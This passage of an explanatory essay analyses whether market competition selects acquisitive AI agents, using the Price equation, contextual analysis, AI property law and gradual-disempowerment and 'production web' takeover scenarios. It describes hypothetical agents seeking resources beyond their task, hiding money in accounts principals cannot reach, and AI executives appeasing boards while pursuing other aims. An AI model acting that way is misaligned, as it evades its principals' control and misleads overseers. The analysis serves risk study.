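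A firm's share of grasping agents can fall without any selection inside the firm, so the within-firm term is easy to misinterpret. Suppose firm A copies all its agents at the same rate, giving 120 grasping and 30 modest. The developer then updates the grasping model, and six of those agents become modest. Firm B keeps all its agents, and the update makes four of them modest. The table is the same as before, but neither firm chose between agents. An analyst can detect this by applying the simple equation inside each firm, where the covariance will be zero and δ will account for the whole fall.

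The terms also don't always equal the difference that each process made. Okasha and Otsuka show this by asking what would have happened if the firms had grown equally. In the original case, the grasping share would have fallen by 4 points, so unequal growth did add 6. But suppose firm A had cut its grasping share by 8 points and firm B had made no cut. The between-firm term would still be +6, but the within-firm term would be −4.8, because firm A's larger cut applied to a growing share of the agents. The total would be a rise of 1.2 points, compared with a fall of 4 under equal growth, so unequal growth would have made a difference of 5.2 points, not 6. Because the two processes interact, the total can't be divided into a separate contribution from each.

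### Growth that the AI did not cause

Now suppose that firm A grew because a bank gave it a cheap loan, and that it would have opened the same shops with modest agents. The numbers in the table would stay the same, so the between-firm term would still be +6 points, even though the agents didn't cause the growth.

Okasha and Otsuka describe this problem using Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for*. There is selection of grasping agents whenever grasping is correlated with leaving more successors, but there is selection for grasping only when grasping causes the difference. The loan produces selection of grasping agents without selection for grasping, so a bank that lent to a modest firm next year would reverse the result. Hendrycks's argument requires selection for grasping, because he predicts that competition will keep rewarding the trait.

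Chance can have the same effect as the loan. *Natural Selection beyond Life?* notes that the covariance "may also be inflated by pure chance". With only two firms this is nearly unavoidable, because one will almost always grow faster and their mixes will almost always differ a little. A non-zero between-firm term is therefore no evidence on its own that AI affected any firm's growth.

This is because the equation is an identity. Its right-hand side restates the change on the left, and an analyst can calculate it only after the change has happened. Okasha and Otsuka compare the usual reading of the terms to asking where the money in a purse came from, when the mathematics only sorts it into coins and notes. To learn what caused the change, an analyst has to add a causal model, meaning a set of assumptions about what affects what, and test it.

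Some writers worry less about this. *The Price Equation Program* presents the two terms as the changes that selection causes between groups and within them. *Price's equation made clear* goes further and says that group selection and kin selection are two ways of thinking about one process, and that the long dispute between their supporters was mostly about nothing. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) proposes the two-level equation for competition among departments, teams and firms because the equation involves no assumptions about causes.

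Martins and Nomura take a position in between. They hold that the terms alone do not settle the level at which selection acts, but that the division can be informative about causes when its assumptions fit the process. That seems right for the retail case. The +6 points are a result of arithmetic, and we can treat them as an effect of competition only if there is separate evidence that grasping agents won firm A its customers.

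### By-products across levels, and contextual analysis

The between-firm term can also mislead when the trait does cause copying, if it does so separately for each agent. Okasha and Otsuka again use the example of deer. A herd of fast deer does better than a herd of slow ones only because each fast deer does better. The biologist George Williams called this a "fortuitous group benefit", as opposed to the benefit of a trait that evolved because it helped the group.

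In the retail case, suppose managers at both firms like the reports that grasping agents write. They install one more grasping agent for every two they already have, and they leave the number of modest agents alone. Firm A goes from 80 grasping and 20 modest agents to 120 grasping and 20 modest. Firm B goes from 20 grasping and 80 modest agents to 30 grasping and 80 modest. The grasping share across both firms rises from 50% to 60%, and the two-level equation gives +3.6 points between firms and +6.4 within them.

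Yet an agent's firm did not affect how many successors the agent left. A grasping agent left 1.5 at either firm, and a modest agent left one. Firm A's number of agents grew faster only because more of them were grasping at the start, so the +3.6 points are a by-product of choices about individual agents.

Samir Okasha's book on the levels of selection deals with such cases at length. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* explains, Okasha calls them "cross-level by-products" and discusses contextual analysis as a way to deal with them. This is a multiple regression, a statistical method for estimating the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. For AI agents it would be:

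successors = a + b₁ × (the agent's own trait) + b₂ × (the firm's average trait) + error

The number b₁ is the effect of being grasping, compared with modest agents at the same firm. The number b₂ is the effect of working at a firm with more grasping agents, compared with agents of the same kind elsewhere. For the well-liked reports, b₁ is 0.5 and b₂ is zero, so the by-product disappears.

Biologists have used the method on animals. *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations* reports a regression of each male's reproductive success on his own aggression in mating and on the average aggression of the males in his pool. The researchers defined group selection as only what the pool average explained beyond the male's own aggression.

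In the original retail case, b₁ is about −0.31 and b₂ about +1.15. These coefficients correspond to changes in the grasping share of −6.25 points from the agents' own traits and +8.25 points from their firms. The sum is still +2, but the firm effect is larger than the +6 from the Price equation. Firm A had more of the kind of agent that both firms were cutting back, so its raw growth rate understates the firm effect.

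Contextual analysis does not account for the loan, though. If a loan paid for firm A's new shops, b₂ is still +1.15, because the firm with the loan also has more grasping agents. An analyst could add loans to the regression, but two firms are too few to separate the effect of loans from the effect of grasping agents. That takes many firms, including some that borrowed cheaply and had few grasping agents.

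Contextual analysis, the regression method, also has trouble with one kind of case. Suppose each retailer has room for exactly 100 agents, and grasping agents push out modest ones. Neither firm can grow, so the between-firm term in the Price equation is zero. But an agent at firm A faces more grasping rivals than an agent at firm B, so the regression shows a firm effect. Okasha thought the Price equation handled this case better. Other philosophers have defended the regression or rejected both methods for such cases, and some argue that when the levels interact, there is no definite answer to how much each contributed. Contextual analysis looks like the better choice for a market in which firms can expand freely, but a sensible analyst would report both figures and explain any gap.

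### The data a real calculation would need

To do this for actual firms, a researcher would need:

1. The number of agents, or the amount of AI use, at each firm on two dates, broken down by model and system prompt. The records have to include firms that closed in between. They also have to mark firms that started using AI in between, which have no starting mix and so need a term of their own.
2. A behavioural test of each combination of model and prompt, showing whether it seeks budget or access that its task does not require.
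3. A log of what happened to each agent, such as whether the firm kept, copied, re-instructed or removed it, or the developer updated it. Otherwise updates look like selection.
4. Each firm's growth in revenue or customers, along with other likely causes of growth, such as loans, location and earlier growth.
5. Enough firms for the regression to tell these causes apart or, better, an experiment that assigns models to firms at random.

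Revenue matters because W measures growth in the number of agents, and a firm can install more agents without selling more goods. W equals the firm's revenue growth multiplied by the growth in its agents per unit of revenue, and only revenue growth reflects success against competitors.

### Measurements of adoption and switching

No existing dataset has all five. Even estimates of the share of firms that use AI vary widely with how researchers measure it. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries and found that about 70% of firms used it. The US Census Bureau put the figure at 17 to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic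 Impact*, a review of such datasets, warns that the datasets measure different things and can lead to different conclusions.

More information is available about which models firms use, though the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) notes that market-share data are hard to obtain. It also finds that models stay at the frontier of quality and price for only a few months. The number of active text models rose from 22 in January 2024 to 453 in April 2026, so firms have plenty of variation to choose from.

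Evidence on how often firms switch developers is mixed. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) reports data from Ramp, which processes card payments and bills for US businesses. In May 2026, Anthropic led OpenAI among Ramp's customers by 41% to 39%, and Begeek concludes that firms move easily between the two. But a survey cited in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) found that only 11% of enterprise teams had changed provider in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used.

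These findings are consistent if firms mostly add developers without dropping the old ones, as *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* argues. A workshop summary, MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, likewise reports that demand for a new model rarely comes from users of another developer's models. Much of the change inside firms therefore seems to follow developers' release schedules. Firms still decide whether to upgrade, but they are often choosing between an old and a new version of the same developer's model.

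Some firms do not upgrade. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), found old and new versions in use at the same time, and suggests that what customers have already built around a model affects which model they use now. That would help a model persist for reasons unrelated to its behaviour. Consumers seem to switch often. Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, describes a study of US card payments in which people often switched or cancelled AI subscriptions, but such data are weak evidence about purchasing agents at firms.

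*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the first item on the list. It uses records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service of how much each firm used each model each day from July 2023 to June 2025. The share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% to 50%, but most of those firms still put over 90% of their use on a single model. A researcher could use these records to calculate both terms of the Price equation for any trait that someone had measured in the models. But the records cover only the models that Azure offered, and they don't include the customers' revenue or any test of the models' dispositions.

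Demirer and colleagues also used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers send requests to many models. Its more recent figures show why selection concerns shares rather than totals. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites research finding that closed models, whose weights their developers keep private, handled roughly 80% of the text on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. In July 2026, the closed models of the four leading American developers handled 23% of the text, although their total use had kept rising.

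### Measurements of growth after adoption

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), the most detailed study of firm growth so far, matched Ramp's payment records to employment histories for 21,559 US firms. It counted a firm as an adopter once the firm had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. It estimated the effect of adoption by comparing adopters with firms that would adopt later and spend at a similar level. Among the third of adopters that spent most per employee, headcount was on average about 10% higher over the two years after adoption. The other adopters showed no detectable change.

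These data show something very close to the cheap-loan problem. Venture capital funds had backed 34% of the adopters but only 9.5% of the firms that never adopted, and adopters were already growing faster before they bought any AI. Comparing early with late adopters removes much of this difference. But among the heavy spenders, early and late adopters already differed noticeably in three of the eleven pre-adoption months that the researchers checked, so some of the 10% may reflect growth that was already under way.

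*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in OpenAI's customer records. Public companies that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise had median revenue of about $2.3 billion, compared with $210 million for those that had not. Some evidence suggests that AI has little effect on growth or productivity. Over 80% of the firms that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported no impact from AI in the previous three years, and *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that firms with deeper adoption did not consistently have higher revenue per employee. But ITIF, a technology policy institute, highlights a study by Tania Babina and colleagues in which firms that increased their share of AI workers faster also had faster growth in sales per worker between 2018 and 2024.

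Random assignment avoids the problem of loans and earlier growth. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports randomized experiments at a large online retailer, where the effect of generative AI on sales ranged from undetectable to a 16.3% increase, depending on the task. This is good evidence that AI can increase a retailer's sales. But the experiments compared AI with the retailer's usual practice, and answering the question about grasping requires comparing two kinds of AI.

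None of these studies measured whether the AI systems were acquisitive, so nobody can yet calculate either term for that trait. But the growth figures allow a rough estimate of how fast between-firm selection could work. Suppose half of all agents are at firms that use only acquisitive models and grow by 10% over two years, and the other half are at firms that use only modest models and do not grow. The acquisitive share would rise by about 2.4 points. Kharazian and colleagues' estimate of about 32% for heavy spenders 18 months after adoption would raise it by about seven points.

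Model replacement has been much faster. The ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of its traffic, and none of them had existed that February. Every customer present in February was sending none of its traffic to those models, so the between-firm term for the period is exactly zero. All of the change came from existing customers switching models and from new customers. OpenRouter's users are mostly young software companies, which probably switch faster than a chain of shops would. Still, the difference in speed is large enough to suggest that, for now, an acquisitive disposition would spread or disappear mainly through developers' releases and firms' choices among them, and much less through firms outgrowing one another.

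The between-firm term could become large if firms with grasping agents expand their use of AI much faster than other firms do, even if they take no customers from competitors. Among organisations that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025, the amount of text it produced rose almost fourfold in nine months, far more than their business could plausibly have grown.

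## Tracing who ends up with the resources

When an organisation quadruples its use of AI, it devotes more computing power to AI systems. The systems may still have no more money than before, and no more say in how the organisation spends it. A party can hold a resource in at least four ways:

- Legal title: the law recognises the party as the owner, so a court will help it recover the resource from anyone who takes it.
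- Discretion over use: the party chooses what to do with the resource, within whatever limits the owner sets.
- Compute that runs one's copies: computing power, or compute, goes to running more copies of the party itself. Only software can hold a resource in this way.
- The ability to keep it against the principal's wishes: the principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf the AI system acts, tries to take the resource back and fails.

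Among people too, one person can have discretion over resources, or be able to keep them, while another has title to them. A pension fund manager has discretion over money that belongs to retired teachers. An embezzler who has moved stolen money abroad may be able to keep it, but has no title to it.

### A ledger for a better model

Suppose retailer A switches to a better purchasing model and earns an extra $10 million in a year.

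| Recipient | Share of the extra $10 million |
|---|---|
| The firm's owners | $6 million |
| Staff and suppliers | $2.5 million |
| The developer, for running the model | $1.5 million |
| The model | Nothing |

The model legally owns none of the money. It also has no more discretion than the old model, because it chooses stock within the same budget. It has more compute, since firm A now runs more copies of it, and part of the developer's fee pays for the chips and electricity they use. But firm A directs those copies, and they stop running when it cancels the contract.

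The model has spread, so it has done very well by Hendrycks's measure of fitness. Whether it keeps doing well depends on what the developer does with the fee. If running the model costs $900,000, the developer has $600,000 of the fee left, which it may spend on training a successor. If the successor is better, firm A upgrades, and the old model goes from hundreds of copies to none. Some of its traits may survive in the successor, but the model cannot invest the money it earns in its own future, as a shareholder could.

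Small differences in the arrangement change who ends up with the resources. Firm A could let the model spend $2 million on stock without approval, as the owners of experimental AI-run shops let agents spend smaller sums. Or the model could move some of that money into a cryptocurrency account that only it has the password to.

| Case | Title | Discretion | Compute for its copies | Can keep the money |
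|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original ledger | No | No more than before | More | No |
| A $2 million budget | No | Yes | More | No, because firm A can cut the budget overnight |
| Sole access to an account | No | Yes | More | Yes, while it keeps running and nobody else gets the password |

An auditor could check the first three using property records, spending permissions and cloud bills. The fourth is harder to observe because it makes no difference until the principal tries to take the resource back. Firm A could test for it by withdrawing a budget without warning and checking whether the money returns.

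### Current law on AI ownership

US law does not treat AI systems as legal persons with their own rights and duties, as AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains. An AI system therefore cannot own anything.

Several states have legislated to keep it that way. AI Frontiers counts bills in twelve states since 2022, four of which have become law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. It describes all four laws as bans on AI personhood, but they differ. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) reports that Idaho's law forbids granting personhood to AI, and Utah's forbids any government body to grant or recognise it. North Dakota's legislators removed the prohibition from their bill before passing it and left a general definition of "person". Tennessee's law, from April 2026, also defines "person", and the definition excludes AI, algorithms, software and any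 type of machine, according to a summary by the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

None of this prevents AI from running a company that owns things. Liebman notes that corporations are still legal persons in Idaho and Utah, and AI Frontiers observes that the new laws don't settle whether a nonperson can run one. Tennessee's sponsor wrote in *Machines Are Tools, People Are Persons* that the law "does not change corporate law". Some lawyers think existing company law allows a workaround in which someone sets up a limited liability company, commits it in writing to follow a particular program's decisions, and then resigns as its only member. The program would own nothing, but it would direct a company with no human owner. Other lawyers doubt that this would work.

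Some pending bills would close the gap. *Ohio House Bill 469* would bar AI systems from holding title to property and from serving as a company's officer, director or manager. A 2026 Missouri Senate bill has a similar rule about company roles.

Elsewhere, lawmakers are considering the opposite. Supporters of a Delaware proposal, writing in Fortune (2026), want to create a new entity called the "artificial intelligence company" so that lawsuits have a defined target when an autonomous system does harm. Jenkins (2026), a writer on corporate law, expects the bill to reach the state's legislature in 2027. The entity would still have owners, and it is meant partly to shield them from liability. Argentina's government has gone further. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that it sent its Congress a bill for a "non-human corporation". AI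 agents would run the corporation, and it could hold assets without any human shareholders, but a human would still have to answer for its debts.

The difference between title and discretion also matters for rules against money laundering, which require companies to name a "beneficial owner", the person who ultimately owns or controls them. Knobel, in *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?*, considers a company that a person registers but only an AI system controls. The person has the title and the AI system has the discretion, so a register that named only one of them would be misleading.

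Lawyers also disagree about whether AI systems *should* be able to own property. AI Frontiers describes an argument by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein that property rights could make advanced systems easier to hold to account, because a court could fine a system that owned something. The danger is that a capable system would use the same rights to build up wealth and political influence. AI Frontiers adds that a powerful enough system might do this without any legal status, and so hold resources in the fourth way without the first.

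### Gradual disempowerment

Even if people keep legal ownership of everything, the things they own could stop serving most of them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not run without people. People have explicit influence, such as voting and choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because they are needed. A firm has to pay enough to attract workers, and a government needs the cooperation of its taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does the work and the thinking more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken.

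The process would go roughly like this:

1. Firms replace workers wherever AI is cheaper. Wages become a smaller part of all income, and the threat to strike loses its force.
2. Governments collect less tax from wages and more from automated firms. They start to resemble rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue and have less reason to bargain with their citizens.
3. Officials hand over more of their decisions to AI, and AI systems produce more of what people read and watch.
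4. Each change speeds up the others. Firms that profit from automation lobby for rules that favour it, for example, and AI-made media affect what voters will accept.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people lose influence compared with AI systems but may live better than ever. In the absolute kind, they struggle to get what they need to live.

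This can happen without any AI system wanting resources. People make the early decisions, for ordinary reasons such as cost. Kulveit and colleagues state that the process does not depend on coordinated power-seeking by AI. A retailer whose agents seek few resources would contribute to it as much as one whose agents seek many, provided that both replaced the same number of staff. Agents that seek more resources might speed it up.

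Some years later, Firm A might again earn an extra $10 million, with $6 million going to its owners. But the firm has let most of its staff go, so staff receive $200,000 in wages and the other $3.8 million goes to automated suppliers and the developer. The owners put $5.5 million of their share into more AI because their competitors are doing the same. Every dollar still belongs to a person or to a company with human owners, but the owners and staff together have $700,000 to spend on their own lives. In the first year, they would have had $5 million if the owners had spent half their share on themselves and the staff had earned $2 million.

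Meanwhile, the firm has delegated discretion to the AI systems. It has also lost much of its ability to take that discretion back, even though no system is resisting, because it no longer employs anyone who knows how to buy stock. Switching the agents off would put it out of business. To the owners, this may feel much like the account with the secret password, but the two problems need different prevention, because better-behaved agents would solve the password problem without replacing the missing buyers.

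### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, told a more specific story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Technology companies sell software that recommends more profitable decisions to managers, and the software turns out to do nearly all of a manager's job. Firms that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated firms close deals faster, so they trade more and more with one another in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, and eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from firms outside it. One of them develops software that can improve the management software. Within a few years nearly all their human workers have left, with generous severance pay.

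People benefit at first because the web sells them goods very cheaply. This also makes the web hard to stop, since American antitrust cases depend on showing harm to consumers, and regulators can't find any. The firms stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and regulators lose the paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their own companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they depend on the firms' well-defended facilities for their basic needs. The firms keep producing until they use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

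Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another, the banks automate and keep up. They all end the same way because the competitive pressure to produce is the same. Critch calls such a pressure a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to continue whichever agents carry out its steps. For example, a group walking to a restaurant still gets there even if different people lead at different moments, and anyone who wanders off soon rejoins.

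If that is right, it matters less than it seems whether competition selects AI systems or firms. Competition favours fast production, whichever firm or model supplies it. Critch thinks it would help to make every AI system care about human survival and to reduce the competitive pressure, and that both are probably necessary.

The early stages of the story do not require any AI system to seek resources, only managers who want to keep up with their competitors. By the ending, the firms' software must have aims that differ from the owners', because a system that did what its owners wanted would stop before using up their oxygen. Critch likewise says that each company loosely aims to maximise production, but that its real objectives are opaque parameters that developers tuned for productive business. In a faster version, the actors are autonomous organisations, which are programs that trade in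 a digital currency without human managers. They buy computing power to become better bargainers, acquire property companies and finally divide the Earth between them. These systems do seek resources, but it is hard to say whether they seek more than their task requires, because no amount of resources would complete the task of maximising production.

### Owners' control of their firms

One objection to both accounts is that owners can still give orders. If firm A's owners dislike what its software is doing, they can replace the software, and if they would rather spend the firm's profits on themselves than on another data centre, they can pay themselves a dividend.

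Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, replies with a historical comparison in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned nearly all the capital and ran the government. They were in the best position to buy the factories and railways, yet within a century or two they had become minor players. Most of the growth came in new kinds of business, which landowners did not understand and could not easily invest in. Because they couldn't tell how much a factory would earn, they couldn't charge the highest rent it could pay, and the industrialists kept the difference. Millidge expects AI agents to accumulate their own capital in a similar way, from income that the owners of capital fail to capture.

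If 1% of the value goes to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners' share falls by 1% each round and halves after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks incumbents today probably capture less than half of new value. If they kept half in each round, their share would be below 0.1% after ten rounds.

But the aristocrats lost out to other people. The comparison works only if the leaks reach AI systems, and under current law money that leaks from one owner goes to another person or company. Millidge assumes independent AI agents that can hold wealth, but also says there is little economic incentive to build them. Without such agents, the leaks would more likely change which people are rich. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* discusses this possibility and repeats the economist Thomas Piketty's point that large fortunes tend to grow faster than small ones, because the rich save more and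 earn higher returns.

Competition alone would also dilute human owners slowly. Suppose the average firm reinvests 99% of its profits, and one small group of owners reinvests 95% at the same rate of return and lives on the rest. By the time the whole economy has grown 10,000-fold, their wealth has grown about 6,900-fold (10,000^(0.95/0.99)), so they have lost less than a third of their share.

Millidge's argument about control is stronger, because it does not require AI systems to own anything. Shareholders already have little influence over managers, who know the business better and care about it more. Someone who owns a tiny share of 500 companies through an index fund has almost none. AI managers would be faster and harder to follow, so owners could keep their shares but lose any real say in decisions. A board might start with weekly meetings at which the AI chief executive explains its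 decisions, then cut them to one a year after finding that a competitor without such meetings moves faster. Every board might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that did so alone would fall behind.

How far the drift could go depends on the AI. A chief executive that reliably served its board would warn that the firm was heading somewhere the board would hate, and would hand back the money on request. One that kept the board content while doing something else would be defective in a familiar way, and developers are already trying to prevent that. So the objection about owners succeeds to the extent that developers can build AI that stays loyal when nobody is checking. It also protects only owners. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that when AI replaces labour, society has less reason to care about people in general and those who already hold power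 become harder to dislodge. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the work people do.)

### Taxes and regulation

Governments could tax automated firms and distribute the proceeds, or require humans to make certain decisions. Governments have a great deal of leverage because property depends on them. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), Kulveit argues that owning something often means little more than having a row in a database that a state or company keeps and the state backs with force.

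Kulveit and colleagues answer that relying on the state only shifts the burden. Benefits paid from a tax on AI would keep people fed, but those people would then depend on a government that no longer needs their work, taxes or military service. Critch answers that countries compete too. In the version of the story with automated banks, regulators demand detailed reports, and some countries relax their rules to attract the firms. Those countries boom, and the stricter ones give in or lose importance. By the end, shutting the web down would mean civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them.

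This seems to underestimate governments' willingness to act. The United States, its allies and China account for most of the world economy, and they have imposed heavy regulation and even gone to war over much smaller threats than human extinction. If their AI advisers honestly warned them of what was coming, a handful of governments would have the motive and the means to agree on limits. A reader of Critch's post similarly objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers can turn against them.

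Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes this a general criticism of gradual scenarios. These scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but almost none that holds it back, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička thinks people would interpret what was happening to them, organise and fight over it, perhaps well before the technology matured. This makes a smooth decline less likely, but Jedlička expects the conflict itself to be a major source of disruption.

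The laws on AI personhood are a small example of such a reaction. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, which summarises a study of the bills, lists their sponsors' main motives as religion, liability for harm, child safety and hostility to environmentalism. The laws also show how badly a reaction can miss the problem, because they deny AI systems legal title, which is the one way of holding resources that gradual disempowerment does not require.

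When people resist probably matters more than whether they object at all. Strikes and mass refusals work because firms and armies need the people taking part. That dependence gives people strong bargaining power, which the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe would weaken year by year.

### Human demand

In standard economics, production follows what people want to buy. Firms seek profit, but the profit goes to owners and workers who spend it, so even a fully automated economy would make what humans were willing to pay for.

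One difficulty is that people with more money have more influence on demand. Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, and finds that labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Wages need not collapse, because a shrinking share of a fast-growing total can be a steady amount. But nearly all new income would go to the owners of capital, especially compute, so firms would produce what those owners want, and people who owned nothing would have little influence on production.

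Firms' purchases of machinery are demand too. If owners keep reinvesting to keep up with competitors, most production can consist of making more productive equipment for a very long time. Humans would still be the final customers in principle, but only when somebody decided to stop investing and start consuming, and in the production web no one can make that decision.

Kulveit questions whether human demand would stay independent. Parents can change what a five-year-old wants by explaining, persuading or choosing what the child sees, and much more capable AI systems might affect adults in the same way. AI systems would then steer production by influencing what people buy.

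Kulveit also points out that AI systems might become consumers. If they had their own goals and the capital to pursue them, firms would have reason to serve them as customers. This would depart further from human-centred production than anything in the ledger. Besides discretion over a budget, the systems would need either legal title to the money, which a law like Argentina's might give them indirectly, or the ability to keep it when their principals wanted it back.

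## When choosing AI for profit produces acquisitive AI

An AI system that shopped for itself would need goals of its own, and no retailer goes looking for those. A retailer choosing between purchasing agents looks at what they earn. If it ends up with acquisitive agents anyway, four conditions have probably held:

1. The models on offer differ in how acquisitive they are, and the difference shows in what they do.
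2. The more acquisitive models bring in more revenue in the place where someone makes the choice.
3. The deployer does not see what the acquisitiveness costs, or somebody else bears the cost.
4. The models stay acquisitive where extra resources no longer help the principal.

If a bigger budget brings in more revenue than it costs, once the firm has counted everything, then the job needed the bigger budget, and asking for it is ordinary competence. Persistence is on the list for the same reason.

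### Differences that show in behaviour

People can't select for a trait that never appears. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulation of reinforcement learning that had 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer had a hidden quality that set its chance of earning a reward, and some answers also had a trait that didn't affect the reward. Training made the trait more common when it appeared more often among good answers, and rarer when it appeared more often among bad ones. If no answer displays a trait, training can't change how common it is, however useful the trait might have been.

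The same limit applies to real models, because training can reward only behavior that the model produces. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration determines which motivations the reward can act on. If a model never requests a bigger budget during training, the reward cannot strengthen or weaken its tendency to request one.

A deployer can deliberately hide the difference between models by giving its agents a narrow mandate. If firm A's agents may only reorder items from a fixed list, within a fixed budget, a grasping model and a modest one will place the same orders and bring in the same revenue. Firm A then has no reason to prefer the grasping model, and no way to notice which agents are grasping. If half of them run on the grasping model when the mandate begins, half still will when it ends. A manager who then gives them a free hand,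 because they have behaved perfectly for two years, may be surprised by how the grasping ones act. The mandate also costs firm A the extra money freer agents would have earned, so it will probably last only while that sum is small or competitors accept the same limits.

### Revenue where someone makes the choice

Grasping can raise revenue directly. An agent with a large budget can buy in bulk, and sales data from other departments may help it forecast demand. Grasping can also spread without raising revenue at all, if it happens to go with something that does. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking" and describe it with Price's equation, which they apply to a model's answers in place of a population of organisms:

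change in the trait = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω × Δs)

Here, s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which one training step multiplies the answer's probability. ω corresponds to the number of successors in the case of agents. Δs is any change in the answer's trait score. For a trait that readers can judge from the text alone, Δs is zero, because the same request is equally greedy whichever version of the model wrote it.

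For example, a purchasing model asks for extra budget in 40% of its practice orders. Those orders succeed 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest, because the model tends to ask when it has already found a promising supplier, not because asking helps. A training step then makes each successful order 10% more likely and each failed one about 14% less likely, so that the probabilities still add up to one. This single step raises the share of orders in which the model asks from 40% to about 41.1%, and a training run has many steps.

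When a manager chooses between agents matters because an agent can raise profit during a trial and lower it later. Firm A buys $10 million of stock a year. In a three-month trial, its grasping agents get 3% off by threatening to take their orders elsewhere, a discount worth $300,000 over a full year. Suppliers then start quoting those agents 4% more than the old price, which costs the firm $400,000 a year. A manager who decides at the end of the trial picks the grasping agents, but would pick the modest ones after waiting a year.

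Grasping agents can therefore lose their advantage if suppliers or customers trust them less, as when customers learn that a shop's AI assistant pushes them into needless extras. But this requires that the other side can tell grasping agents from others and expects to deal with them again. A supplier that makes a single sale through an anonymous online marketplace can't tell which kind of agent is buying and doesn't expect to deal with it again.

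### Costs that the deployer misses or passes on

Suppose a grasping agent raises firm A's revenue by $500,000 a year. It also orders too much, which costs the firm $200,000 in storage and spoiled goods, and gets some of its best deals by misleading small suppliers, who lose $400,000.

| What firm A counts | Value of choosing the grasping agent |
|---|---|
| Revenue only | +$500,000 |
| Revenue and its own costs | +$300,000 |
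| Revenue, its own costs and the suppliers' losses | −$100,000 |

Better bookkeeping would cut the gain to $300,000, but the grasping agent would still be more profitable. Liability would make the firm count the suppliers' losses too, provided that the suppliers could prove them. A firm that expects to escape some claims will multiply the damages by its chance of paying them, and here that chance has to exceed 75% before the modest agent becomes the better choice. That seems difficult for small suppliers to achieve, since they would have to discover that an AI agent had misled them, obtain the records and pay a lawyer. Courts could compensate for a low recovery rate with larger awards, but if suppliers recovered damages in only a quarter of cases, the awards would have to be more than three times the loss.

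### Persistence where the principal no longer gains

Soubki and colleagues found that a habit can persist after it stops being useful. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with four possible answers. Most versions of the model also got a hint with each question, such as a remark that another person had suggested answer D. They rewarded the model for the right answer, whether or not it agreed with the hint. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. They then tested every version on 512 questions with only wrong hints.

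The models whose training hints had been right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. Hints had almost no effect on the models trained with less accurate hints or none. A simple explanation is that a guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model scores better in training if it learns to follow hints that are right half the time.

The model was rewarded only for correct answers, so the reward was not at fault. A purchasing model could similarly learn to request more money on orders where it often helps, and keep requesting it on orders where it never does. It is harder to tell how far such a habit would spread. The model was tiny by current standards and was tested on the same kind of arithmetic it was trained on, so the result is poor evidence on whether an agent that habitually requests bigger stock budgets would also start requesting access to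 the payroll.

Soubki and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows the unwanted trait. A developer could include practice orders that the budget already covers, and penalize the model for requesting more. A narrow mandate, such as a budget that lapses after each order, prevents the agent from building up money, though the agent may be as acquisitive as before. Liability and trust help less, because both depend on somebody noticing harm, and an agent that quietly keeps access it doesn't need may harm nobody for years.

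### Hiring an agent greedier than its owner

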